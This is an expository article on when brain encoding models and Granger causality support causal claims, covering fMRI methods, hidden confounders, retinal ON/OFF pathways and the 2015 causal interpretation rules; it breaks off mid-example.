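# From prediction to cause: when encoding models show that brain regions, or neural networks, process a stimulus in the same way

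## Encoding models, causes and three meanings of shared processing

An encoding model is a fitted function that predicts brain activity from features of a stimulus, such as the words of a story or the movement in a film. Neuroscientists use these models to map which parts of the brain respond to which kinds of information. Many now take the features from artificial neural networks, and the resulting models predict activity across large areas of the cortex. This raises two questions. If a model predicts a brain region's activity, has the researcher found a cause of that activity? If the same features predict activity in two regions, do both process the stimulus in the same way?

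### Fitting and testing a model

In a typical study, a person listens to a story while lying in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity, in many thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used recordings from three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts. The scanner took a reading every two seconds, which gave them roughly 33,000 readings per voxel for fitting their models.

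The researchers fed the same stories, as text, to language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word. Each layer of such a network turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, using the words before it as context. In OPT-30B, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, the vector has 7,168 entries. This vector is the stimulus-representation, the researcher's numerical stand-in for the story. The stimulus properties are the real features of the story that affect the brain, and the vector may miss some of them.

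A regression then predicts each voxel's reading as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, Antonello and colleagues gave the regression the vectors from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier. For OPT-30B, this makes 28,672 weights per voxel, nearly as many as there are readings. A regression with that many weights will overfit, matching the noise in its training data and doing badly on anything new.

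Ridge regression, the usual remedy, penalises large weights. In the form that *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) gives, it looks for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where Y holds the brain readings and X the features. The first term is the error of the prediction. The second grows with the weights, and λ sets how much that matters. Researchers usually choose λ by fitting on one part of the training data and checking on another.

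The model is tested on data that were not used to fit it. Antonello and colleagues held out three stories. Their listeners heard two of these five times each and the third ten times. The researchers averaged the responses over the repeats and correlated the averages with the model's predictions. This held-out correlation is the model's predictivity. In one listener it reached 0.82 in the best voxels, where 1 is a perfect match.

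How far such a result generalizes depends on which data the researcher held out when fitting the model. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) distinguishes tests on new measurements of the same stimuli, on new stimuli of the same kind and on stimuli of a different kind. A model that predicts only new measurements of the same stimuli supports claims about those particular stimuli. A model that predicts responses to three new podcast stories supports a claim about podcast stories.

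No model can predict everything, since part of each reading is noise. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation an ideal model could reach. Where listeners hear the same story N times, Antonello and colleagues compute it as

CC_max = 1 / √(1 + (1/N) × (NP/SP))

Here SP is the variance that the stimulus could explain and NP is the variance of the noise. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is about 0.32 for a single playing and 0.73 for an average over ten. A correlation of 0.3 would be close to the ceiling in the first case and less than half of it in the second. When nobody has heard the story twice, researchers can estimate the ceiling from the agreement between listeners, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) does.

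*Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) still uses the recipe of language-model vectors, ridge regression and a held-out story, but it predicts patterns spread over many voxels instead of single voxels. Studies measure activity at different places (a voxel, a region, a sensor on the scalp), so "zone" here means any of these.

Researchers differ in how much they conclude from this kind of correlation. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) concludes that some information in the features is also present in the brain activity. Antonello and colleagues go further, writing that a model which predicts accurately across a range of new stimuli must use representations similar to the brain's. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022)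 concludes that, given certain assumptions, the stimulus properties cause the activity.

### Observing and intervening

Weichwald and Peters (2020) explain in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* that a causal model describes which variables vary together and also predicts what happens when someone disturbs the system from outside. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after someone has set X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it.

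The difference is easiest to see in a causal graph, where an arrow points from each cause to its effect. In this example, two zones, A and B, are each either on or off, and a third variable connects them.

Suppose first that the third variable is speech, which is present half the time and switches both zones on. The graph is A ← speech → B, a common cause. Anyone who sees A on can be certain that B is on, so P(B on | A on) = 1. If a researcher instead switches A on with an electrode at a random moment, B still depends only on speech, so P(B on | do(A on)) = 1/2.

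Suppose instead that A drives a relay M, which drives B, forming the chain A → M → B. As before, seeing A on makes it certain that B is on, but now switching A on also switches B on, so both probabilities equal 1. Recordings of A and B look the same in the two cases. Recording the middle variable as well does not help, because in both graphs A and B are independent once its value is known. To tell the graphs apart, we must intervene or know from another source which way the arrows run.

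In the remaining graph, A → E ← B, the two zones have a common effect but switch on independently. Suppose E is a button that the listener presses whenever at least one zone is on, and the researcher analyses only the moments with a button press. In those moments, if A is off, B must be on. This selection creates a correlation between A and B, even though switching A on would not affect B.

The answer for all three graphs follows from the same rule, that an intervention changes only what lies downstream of the variable it sets. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) states this rule in terms of a variable's descendants in the graph.

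The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another, for instance what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease.
- Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, for instance whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache.
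- A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had someone acted differently, for instance whether this headache would have gone without the aspirin.

The first two examples come from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by which answers at a lower level do not in general settle questions at a higher one. The chain and the common cause are a small example, since they imply all the same associations between A and B but different effects of the electrode.

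In the story experiment the researcher chooses the story, and nothing in the listener's brain influences that choice. No arrow runs into the stimulus S. If, in addition, no outside factor affects both the stimulus and the recording, then for any zone Y

P(Y | do(S)) = P(Y | S)

and an ordinary recording already shows the effect of an intervention. Toneva and colleagues show that this holds whatever the connections between the zones themselves. They build on rules for the causal reading of encoding models that Weichwald and colleagues published in 2015.

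The condition about outside factors can fail in unexpected ways. Antonello and colleagues found that some voxels drift up or down during the first minute of a scan. Meanwhile, their language models had a growing stretch of text as input, so the vectors also encoded how long the story had been running. The regression could use that information to predict the drift, which has nothing to do with language. Time since the start of the scan was a common cause of the vector and the reading. This confound inflated measured performance by up to 20%, mostly in areas that process the sound of speech, so the researchers dropped the first 100 seconds of each test story.

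Another problem is that choosing a story sets all of its properties at once. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give an example from vision. Volunteers watched short silent film clips, and a model based on labels for the objects and actions in them predicted activity in high-level visual areas. It also predicted activity in early visual areas and areas that respond to motion, because certain objects tend to come with certain kinds of movement. Once the researchers added features for movement, the labels contributed to predictions only in the high-level areas. The experimenters had intervened on the clips, but they had not varied the objects while holding the movement constant.

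### Same information, same response, same role

With two zones there is more room for confusion. Toneva and colleagues imagine a reader in whom one zone responds to complicated grammar and another to abstract meaning. A language-model vector contains both kinds of information, so it will predict both zones, and a map of predictivity will show them in the same colour. "The two zones share processing" could then mean any of these:

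- Same information: the activity of both zones depends on the same stimulus property, so that someone who could see either zone would learn something about that property.
- Same response: a change in the stimulus changes both zones alike, which in do-notation means that P(Y₁ | do(S)) and P(Y₂ | do(S)) match.
- Same role: whatever comes next, whether other zones or behaviour, uses both alike, so that setting either one from outside would have the same consequences.

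Two zones can carry the same information and still respond quite differently, although zones with the same response do carry the same information. Neither similarity shows what role a zone plays. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word "representation" for activity that serves to convey information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A researcher can find information in a zone even if nothing else in the brain uses it.

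The retina has a case simple enough to check all three claims. In *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, Kuffler (1953) recorded from single cat ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, while moving a spot of light a fraction of a millimetre wide across the retina. On-centre cells fired when the spot came on at the centre of their patch of retina or went off in the surrounding ring. Off-centre cells did the reverse. If an on-centre and an off-centre cell share the same patch and a light flashes at its centre, the on-centre cell fires faster and the off-centre cell stops firing.

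The split happens one step earlier, in the bipolar cells that connect the light receptors to the ganglion cells. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* (Ichinose and Habib, 2022) describes the mechanism. The light receptors release the transmitter glutamate in the dark and less of it in the light. Glutamate excites OFF bipolar cells, so light reduces their activity. ON bipolar cells have a different receptor, through which glutamate inhibits them, so light releases them from inhibition. In the causal graph, the light signal is a common cause that feeds two pathways of opposite sign.

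If we fit an encoding model to each ganglion cell, with brightness at the centre as the only feature, the weight will be positive for the on-centre cell and negative for the off-centre cell. If the cells are equally noisy, both models can predict responses to held-out flashes equally well, because the sign of each weight is fitted separately. The cells carry the same information but respond in opposite ways, and predictivity alone does not reveal this difference. Toneva and colleagues use this pair of cells to motivate zone generalization, a measure that compares the predictions of a model fitted to one zone with another zone's activity.

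The role of each pathway depends on the later process. According to Ichinose and Habib, the ON and OFF pathways work together in the visual cortex to pick out the orientation of edges. In other processes, their roles differ. The optokinetic reflex, which makes the eyes follow a moving scene, relies on the ON pathway in fish and mice. Mutant zebrafish without a working ON pathway lack the reflex, as do normal fish given a drug that blocks the pathway. Mice flee or freeze when a dark disc expands above them. This reaction depends on OFF cells, and it disappeared when researchers destroyed the cells of that circuit. The researchers could not have learned this from the cells' responses to light, however precisely they measured them.

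ON and OFF cells are also less neatly opposed than textbooks suggest. Ichinose and Habib report that in one class of ganglion cell, the ON cells have larger receptive fields and briefer responses than the OFF cells. Kuffler could make an "on" cell respond to both the start and the end of a flash by widening the spot or dimming the background, and *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On* describes cells that switch from OFF to ON. So a claim that two zones respond alike, or differently, needs to specify the range of stimuli and conditions it covers.

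### What researchers can set

In most studies of the human brain, researchers control only the stimulus. This lets them test how a zone responds, but not whether its activity is essential for processing the stimulus. Toneva and colleagues point out that testing this would require intervening on the brain directly, for example with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull. Animal researchers can use drugs, mutations and the destruction of chosen cells, as in the experiments on fish and mice. Data from interventions are scarce in cognitive neuroscience, and Weichwald and Peters count that scarcity among the field's main difficulties. Counterfactuals are even harder to test, because a listener can hear a story for the first time only once.

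Artificial networks have none of these restrictions. A researcher with access to a network's internals can read every activation, overwrite any of them and run the rest of the computation to see what changes. The input and any random numbers the network uses can be kept identical. The researcher can therefore run the program again to find out what would have happened if one part of the network had been in a different state at a given moment, whereas for a brain this remains a counterfactual.

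## Granger causality: a cause defined by better prediction

Researchers who cannot intervene on a brain can still record several regions at once and compare the timing of their activity. If activity in one region regularly comes before activity in another and helps to predict it, the first region looks like a cause of the second. The economist Clive Granger took this idea from Norbert Wiener and turned it into a statistical test in 1969. Neuroscientists widely use the test to infer which brain regions influence which others.

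### The two regressions

Take recordings of two zones, X and Y. The test compares two regressions, which Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, set out for neuroscientists. One predicts the present value of Y from the past of Y alone:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + eₜ

The other also uses the past of X:

Yₜ = b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂Yₜ₋₂ + … + c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + uₜ

Here e and u are the prediction errors. If the past of X is useful, u has a smaller variance than e, and X "Granger-causes" Y. The size of the effect is

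F(X→Y) = ln( var(e) / var(u) )

F is zero when the past of X does not improve the prediction of Y, and ln 2 (about 0.69) when it halves the error variance. Swapping X and Y gives the statistic for the other direction. Cekic, Grandjean and Renaud (2017), in *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience*, compare the procedure to an ordinary significance test in multiple regression, which checks whether adding a variable to a model improves its predictions.

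This definition does not involve an intervention, so F does not necessarily measure the effect of stimulating X. A small example shows how much the two can differ.

### A hidden driver

Let H be a signal that nobody records. It is white noise with variance 1, meaning that each value is independent of all earlier ones. H reaches zone X after one time step and zone Y after two, and Y has added noise N, also white and with variance 1:

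Xₜ = Hₜ₋₁

Yₜ = Hₜ₋₂ + Nₜ

The past of Y doesn't help predict Y, because each value of H and N is independent of the earlier ones. The error variance of the first regression is therefore the whole variance of Y, which is 2. But Xₜ₋₁ equals Hₜ₋₂, so adding the past of X to the regression removes the part of Y that comes from H and leaves only the noise, with variance 1. This gives F(X→Y) = ln(2/1) ≈ 0.69. In the other direction F is zero, because the next value of X is a value of H that has not reached Y yet. The analysis therefore gives an arrow from X to Y and none from Y to X.

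However, X does not appear in the equation for Y. If a researcher observes X at 3, the best prediction for Y one step later is 3, but if the researcher sets X to 3 with an electrode, the best prediction is still 0, Y's average. In do-notation, P(Yₜ | do(Xₜ₋₁ = x)) = P(Yₜ) for every x. Ding and colleagues warn that when one process drives two others with different delays, as it does here, the test finds an influence from the early receiver on the late one.

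Conditional Granger causality addresses this problem by adding the past of a third signal to both regressions. When both include H, the error variance is 1 with or without X, so F falls to zero. The same method can show that X affects Y only through a relay, but only if the relay was recorded.

How well the researchers recorded H also matters. Suppose their recording has its own noise, again with variance 1. The regression without X can remove only half of H's contribution to the variance of Y, leaving an error variance of 1.5. Adding X still reduces the error variance to 1, so F is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Including a moderately good recording of the right confounder would therefore still leave more than half of the false effect.

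The test can also miss a real cause. If X copies the previous value of Y without noise and then acts back on Y, stimulating X would change Y. But the past of X contains no information that the past of Y lacks, so F is zero. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, discuss such a system and defend the zero because X has no independent influence. That is reasonable if the aim is to count independent sources of prediction, but the result would mislead someone choosing where to place a stimulating electrode.

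### When prediction does match cause

Granger's own definition was stricter than the usual two-signal version, which Weichwald and Peters say misdescribes his idea. His definition compares a prediction from "all the information in the universe" up to the present with a prediction from all of that information except the past of X. The hidden driver H is not a counterexample to this strict definition, because the information already includes H and the past of X doesn't improve the prediction.

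Although nobody can record everything in the universe, Granger causality still corresponds closely to the causal graph if the researcher has observed all the relevant variables, including every common cause. Weichwald and Peters think that data sets in cognitive neuroscience most likely violate this condition. They add that results may be wrong when the sampling is too slow to separate a cause from its effect in time. Part of their complaint about how people use the method is that software returns a result whether or not these conditions are met.

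They also give an example without any time series, to show that a good predictive model can be a bad guide to interventions. Three variables follow these equations, where the noise terms N are independent and have variance 1:

X₁ = N₁

Y = X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = 10Y + N₂

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. X₂ is ten times Y plus a little noise, so it predicts Y almost exactly. The best prediction of Y from both variables is (X₁ + 10X₂)/101, so the regression gives X₁ a weight of about 0.01 and X₂ a weight of about 0.1. Yet raising X₁ by one unit would raise Y by one unit, while changing X₂ would not affect Y.

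Granger's use of the past guards against this mistake. If X₂ follows Y in time, and the recording of Y is clean and fast enough, the past of X₂ contains only a less precise version of the information already in the past of Y. This protection is weaker when recordings are slow or noisy, and it doesn't work against a hidden driver.

### Bias, information flow and mechanism

In 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger causality in neuroscience that started a dispute with several of the method's developers. The critique concerned the econometrician John Geweke's version of the statistic, which splits F by frequency. This is attractive for brain signals because they oscillate.

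Part of the critique was about estimation. Stokes's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, had shown that fitting the two regressions separately produces large biases or large uncertainties, with false peaks and even negative values at some frequencies. This happens because the two models generally need different numbers of past steps. Suppose the activity of three zones depends on their activity in the previous three steps. If we drop one zone, the remaining two generally can't be described exactly with any finite number of past steps. A short regression then fits them badly, and a long one has so many coefficients that the estimates become erratic.

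*On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues, 2017) repeated the simulation. Its three nodes resonated at 40, 10 and 50 Hz, and the first influenced the second, which influenced the third. Over 100 runs, separate regressions for the full and reduced models gave estimates that were strongly biased with 3 past steps and highly variable with 20. When the researchers fitted only the full model and derived the reduced one from it mathematically, the estimates followed the true values closely and were negligible for a pair of nodes with no connection.

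Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, got the same result from 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 time points each. They pointed out that the solution had already been published and that their own widely used software relied on it. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, agreed that a single fit avoids the problem and regretted having overlooked earlier papers. They maintained that many analysts still fit the two models separately, probably without knowing the danger, so a reader of an older study needs to check which method it used. A single fit also only improves the estimate of F. In the hidden-driver example, even the exact value of F, 0.69, is misleading.

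The two sides did not agree about what F means. In another of the critics' simulations, a node that resonates at 50 Hz drives a second node that resonates at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The three receivers behave quite differently, but their causality curves are identical. At each frequency, F depends on the share of the receiver's power that comes from the driver. A receiver that amplifies 10 Hz amplifies the driver's contribution and its own noise equally at that frequency, so the share does not change.

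Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious defect because neuroscientists usually want to explain an observed effect, such as a 10 Hz rhythm, and F leaves out the dynamics of the zone where that effect occurs. Barnett and colleagues answer that F was always meant to measure directed information flow, not to describe a mechanism. Directed information flow is how much the past of one signal reduces uncertainty about another. For signals with a normal distribution, F is equivalent to transfer entropy, a measure from information theory. Barrett and Barnett had similarly pointed out that multiplying a recording by a constant changes the regression coefficients but not F, so no single number can measure both the strength of a mechanism and the size of its effect on prediction.

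Researchers who want a mechanism can use dynamic causal modelling, in which they specify a few candidate circuits and find which best explains the data. Weichwald and Peters note that the result depends on the prior beliefs built into the candidates, so anyone who rejects those beliefs can reject the result.

Stokes and Purdon doubt that people keep to the distinction in practice, since those who report an information flow from one region to another will tend to think of it as a mechanism. The hidden driver example supports their doubt, because the past of X contains half a bit of information about Y per time step, but none of it travels from X to Y. Barnett and colleagues can correctly reply that their formal definition, like Granger's, conditions on everything else that is relevant, but a recording of a few dozen zones does not meet that condition. "Directed prediction" would be a safer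 name than "information flow" for what such a recording can show.

### Delays in blood flow

With fMRI, even the order of events is uncertain. The blood response peaks about four to six seconds after the neural activity, and the delay differs between regions. According to *Origin of the Time Lag Phenomenon and the Global Signal*, the timing of the blood response can vary by up to several seconds, whereas the response times of visual neurons to different kinds of stimulation differ by less than a tenth of a second. Two zones could therefore respond to a sound at the same instant and still produce signals a second or two apart. If the later signal is also noisier, this matches the hidden-driver example, with neural activity as H and the two blood signals as X and Y.

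In *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008) checked the method against a known answer. They studied rats whose epileptic seizures start in the part of the cortex that processes touch, and confirmed this source with electrodes inside the brain. Their analysis of the fMRI signals identified the same source only after they removed the effects of blood flow.

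*BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* (Webb, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) measured Granger causality between 264 seed regions and 7,266 small regions covering the grey matter in 1,240 people. The results were highly reproducible between two halves of the sample, and also within one man scanned 100 times. But the "sources" lay where the main arteries supply the brain, and the "sinks" lay near large veins, so even a highly reproducible pattern of Granger causality can reflect the layout of blood vessels.

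Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*, give a mathematical argument on the other side. In principle, the blood response cannot create a false positive, an apparent influence where the neural signals have none, if it is "minimum-phase". Roughly, this means that one could work out the present and past of the neural signal from the present and past of the blood signal. The past of the blood signal then holds the same information as the past of the neural signal, so no false influence appears even if regions differ in how fast their blood responds. The researchers found that three biophysical models each meet this condition for a wide range of plausible values. The condition fails if the blood signal dips briefly before it rises, or if the response starts after a real delay instead of building up slowly.

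This result applies only to the yes-or-no test, since the size of F can still change. It also assumes fast sampling, but scanners typically take a reading every second or two, while neural signals pass between regions in milliseconds. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may produce false influences. Faster scanning would not remove every problem, because Webb and colleagues found that their vascular pattern was even stronger in data with a reading every 0.72 seconds. The theory treats each region's blood response as a separate filter on local neural activity. A fluctuation carried by the blood itself, from arteries towards veins, would be a common cause that no property of the filters could rule out.

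Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, suggest the more modest use of comparing F between conditions instead of interpreting a single value. They simulated two zones that influence each other and tested whether F in the fMRI signal rises when the neural influence rises. With a reading every two seconds and moderate noise, they detected the correct relation in 50% of simulated experiments and a false one, in the opposite direction, in 0.5%. When the delay of the blood response differed between the two zones, typically by somewhat under a second, these rates were 27.5% and 8%. Correcting for the delays brought them to 37% and 2%, but the correction requires knowing the delays.

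### Giving credit to features in encoding models

Researchers use the same reasoning in encoding studies when they ask which features of a stimulus a zone responds to. The sounds and meanings of words both predict activity in many voxels, and the two are correlated. To separate them, researchers use variance partitioning. They fit one model with the sound features, one with the meaning features and one with both, then compare how much variance each model explains in held-out data.

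Suppose sound alone explains 20% of the variance in a voxel, meaning alone 15%, and both together 25%. Meaning adds 5 percentage points to what sound explains, and sound adds 10 to what meaning explains. The remaining 10 points are shared, because either set of features could account for them. If the sound features serve as the baseline, as the past of Y does in Granger's test, the effect of meaning in Granger's form is ln(0.80/0.75), or about 0.06. Granger's test needs a significance threshold because extra predictors can never make a regression fit its own training data worse, whereas on held-out data useless features tend to make the predictions worse.

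Encoding models share the weaknesses of Granger causality. The credit a feature gets depends on which other features are in the model. In the film clip example, object labels seemed to predict activity in motion areas until the researchers added features for movement. If an added feature describes its property poorly, a competing feature can still get false credit, just as a noisy recording of H left a false effect of 0.41. A property that the other features fully determine gets no unique credit, even if the zone responds to it.

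In a Granger analysis of two zones, both signals arise in the same brain, and unrecorded processes could drive them both. In an encoding study, the predictor is the stimulus, which the experimenter sets and can randomize, so if the zone's activity reliably depends on the stimulus, the stimulus is a cause of that activity.

This does not extend to the individual features, which occur together in a story. They are also correlated over time, so features of a word can predict brain activity from before the listener hears it. An encoding study can therefore still have a hidden driver, but it will be another property of the stimulus. If a narrator speaks louder in the frightening passages and the model has features for meaning but none for loudness, responses to loudness will be mistaken for responses to meaning. An experimenter can test for this by playing the same words at a constant volume,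 but can't hold a hidden driver in the listener's brain constant in the same way.

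## The 2015 rules for reading encoding models causally

Neuroscientists often write that one brain process "influences" or "modulates" another when their data show only a correlation. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal claims such data can support. They define a cause by intervention, not by prediction as in Granger causality.

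The 2015 rules explain why a randomized stimulus counts as a cause of the activity that depends on it, and why most other combinations of model and experiment don't settle whether a relationship is causal.

### From dependence to cause

Consider an experiment that plays each sound to either the left or the right ear, an example from Weichwald, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging*, a shorter, preliminary version of the argument. Let S be the ear and X the activity of a zone, and suppose X tends to be higher when the sound is on the left. By a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, this dependence has three possible explanations, and more than one may hold:

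- S → X: the choice of ear affects the zone.
- X → S: the zone affects the choice of ear. This could happen if the listener decided where each sound played.
- S ← H → X: a common cause affects both. If all the left-ear sounds came early in the session, H could be the time since the start, because listeners get tired.

Now suppose a coin toss before each sound decides which ear hears it. Neither the listener's brain nor the time influences the coin, so only S → X remains. The effect may still pass through other zones before reaching X. The researcher must also keep all the trials, since selecting them by a common effect of S and X could create a dependence, as the button press did in the earlier example.

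### Two assumptions about graphs and data

The argument relies on the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once we know its direct causes. If two variables are dependent, they must then have some causal connection. Weichwald and Peters consider the condition a mild assumption.

The reverse inference, from independence to the absence of a cause, requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the causal graph and not from a coincidence in the strengths of the arrows. Suppose a sound directly raises the activity of a zone by one unit, but also excites a second zone that lowers it by one unit. The two effects cancel, so the activity is the same with or without the sound. Since the researcher randomized the sound, we can correctly conclude that it has no net effect on the zone, but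 it would be wrong to conclude that no causal path leads from the sound to the zone. Faithfulness assumes that such cancellations don't occur.

Weichwald and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that exact cancellation has probability zero unless some mechanism favours it. The balancing of excitation against inhibition in the brain might be such a mechanism. With limited data, effects that nearly cancel can also be mistaken for independence.

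### The sixteen rules

A decoding model predicts the experimental condition (a stimulus or a response) from brain activity, the reverse of an encoding model. A zone is relevant for encoding if its activity, taken alone, depends on the condition. It is relevant for decoding if removing it from the full set of zones makes the prediction worse, which means it holds information the others lack.

The rules also depend on the type of experiment. In a stimulus-based experiment, such as the one with the sounds, the condition comes before the brain activity. In a response-based experiment it comes afterwards, as when a researcher records the activity that precedes a movement of the left or right hand. The researcher can observe this response, R, but cannot randomize it.

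| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Stimulus-based: the zone is | Response-based: the zone is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | an effect of S (S1) | possibly a cause of R (R1) |
| No | Not tested | not an effect of S (S2) | not a cause of R (R2) |
| Not tested | Yes | undetermined (S3) | undetermined (R3) |
| Not tested | No | undetermined (S4) | undetermined (R4) |
| Yes | Yes | an effect of S (S5) | possibly a cause of R (R5) |
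| Yes | No | an indirect effect of S (S6) | not a direct cause of R (R6) |
| No | Yes | context for S (S7) | context for R (R7) |
| No | No | neither an effect nor context (S8) | neither a cause nor context (R8) |

Rules S1 and R1 need the Markov condition, and S1 also needs the randomization. Rules S2 and R2 need faithfulness, as do the conclusions "indirect" in S6 and "not direct" in R6, because in all four cases we infer from an independence that an arrow is missing.

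Decoding alone cannot establish whether the stimulus affects a zone, as two simple examples show. Suppose zone X₁ responds to the stimulus S and also picks up the fluctuations of zone X₂, which the stimulus does not affect, so that X₁ = S + X₂. A decoder can subtract X₂ from X₁ and recover S exactly. X₂ is therefore highly relevant for decoding, though not an effect of S. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a zone provides "brain state context". Decoding can also miss real effects. In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus affects both zones, but a decoder that has X₁ gains nothing from X₂.

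In response-based experiments, even encoding is ambiguous. If X₁ causes the movement and also drives X₂, the activity of X₂ will depend on the movement although X₂ doesn't cause it. Decoding has the same problem when a common cause is not recorded. In the graph X₂ → X₁ ← H → R, where H is the unrecorded cause and R is the response, neither X₁ nor X₂ affects R. The decoder still uses both, X₁ because it carries information about H, and X₂ because it explains some of the variation in X₁ that doesn't come from H.

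More data would not solve these problems. In *The right tool for the right question*, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017) calculated what each model would find with unlimited data from systems whose equations they had written. In one system, the brightness of an image changes four brain variables by 1, −2, 1 and 2 units per unit of brightness. The encoding model recovers these numbers. The decoding model gives the variables weights of 1/2, 0, 0 and 0, as if brightness affected only the first. If the researcher leaves out the first variable, the third gets a weight of −1/7, although brightness increases it.

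In their other system, brain activity affects performance in a movement task. The encoding model fails here too, giving a negative weight to a variable that improves performance and its largest weight, −12/5, to a variable with no effect on performance. The two researchers call the cases in which encoding and decoding models give reliable causal information "somewhat coincidental and scarce".

### Telling indirect effects from direct ones

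Encoding and decoding models can together identify indirect effects of the stimulus, such as X₂ in the chain S → X₁ → X₂. X₂ depends on the stimulus, so it is relevant for encoding. It is irrelevant for decoding because everything it reveals about the stimulus is already in X₁. If an arrow also ran directly from S to X₂, then by faithfulness X₂ would hold some information about S that the other zones lack. A zone that is relevant for encoding but not for decoding must therefore be an indirect effect.

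"Direct" here means only that the path does not go through another recorded zone. If nobody had recorded X₁, X₂ would count as a direct effect.

Relevance to both encoding and decoding does not show that an effect is direct. Suppose that S and X₂ both drive a third zone, X₃. Once the decoder includes X₃, X₂ becomes useful again because it helps work out how much of X₃ came from the stimulus. X₂ is then relevant to both models but is still an indirect effect.

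The corresponding rule for responses, R6, applies to an example from memory research. Weichwald and colleagues quote a review that used a correlation between the amygdala and the hippocampus to support the view that the amygdala strengthens memory by modulating the hippocampus. On that view, amygdala activity should be related to memory, but the relation should disappear once hippocampal activity is taken into account. Even if both predictions hold, the hippocampus could be driving both the amygdala and memory. The data would show only that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

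### A test on planned reaches

The researchers applied their rules to recordings from 18 men who were learning to make smooth reaching movements with the right hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity in 120 channels of electroencephalography (EEG). Each man made 250 reaches. Each trial began with five seconds of an empty virtual scene, which was the cue to rest. Two patterned balls then appeared, marking the positions of the arm and the target, as the cue to plan the movement but wait. After another 2.5 to 4 seconds, the target turned green and the man reached for it.

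To compare resting with planning, the researchers separated the EEG into six sources of activity and measured the strength of each source's alpha rhythm (8 to 14 cycles per second). They excluded one man because muscle activity contaminated his recording. For the others, the decoding model distinguished planning from resting with an accuracy between 53% and 84%, where guessing would give 50%.

All six sources were relevant for encoding, but only two were relevant for decoding, one in sensorimotor cortex and one in visual cortex. By rule S6, the other four were indirect effects of the instruction. They lay in the anterior cingulate cortex, the precuneus, the border between the precuneus and the cuneus, and probably below the cortex. At least one of the two remaining sources must be a direct effect, because the instruction has to affect at least one recorded source directly. The rules cannot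 determine whether it was the sensorimotor rhythm, the visual rhythm or both.

The findings of four indirect effects depend on negative results. The researchers treated a source as irrelevant if its p-value across the group was above 0.10. The source below the cortex had a p-value of 0.126, and it was individually significant for decoding in three of the 17 men. More data could show that it is relevant, as the researchers acknowledge for such results in general. Scalp recordings also mix signals from different places, and Weichwald and Peters say this can disrupt the independences that the rules depend on.

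The design also does not meet S1's randomization requirement. The instruction came before the brain activity, so the activity could not have caused it. But rest always came before planning, so time within the trial could be a common cause of both. For example, after staring at an empty scene for five seconds, a man may be more alert because he expects something to happen.

Another problem is that the planning instruction consisted of two patterned balls, so the visual rhythm may have changed because something appeared on the screen, not because people were planning a movement. Showing the same balls to people who only had to watch them would help separate these explanations. Randomizing the order of rest and planning would not, because the balls would still appear only with the instruction to plan.

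### Which property of the stimulus?

The same difficulty arises in encoding studies that use rich stimuli, but with many more properties. Suppose that a zone's activity, Y, equals one property of the stimulus, X₁. The stimuli have another property, X₂, which does not affect the zone. Both properties have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation across the stimuli is 0.8.

A researcher who has measured only X₂ will fit the model Ŷ = 0.8X₂, with a predictivity of 0.8, which would be an excellent result in fMRI. When X₂ happens to be 1, Y averages 0.8. But if the researcher edits the stimuli so that X₂ is 1 and X₁ stays as it was, Y still averages 0.

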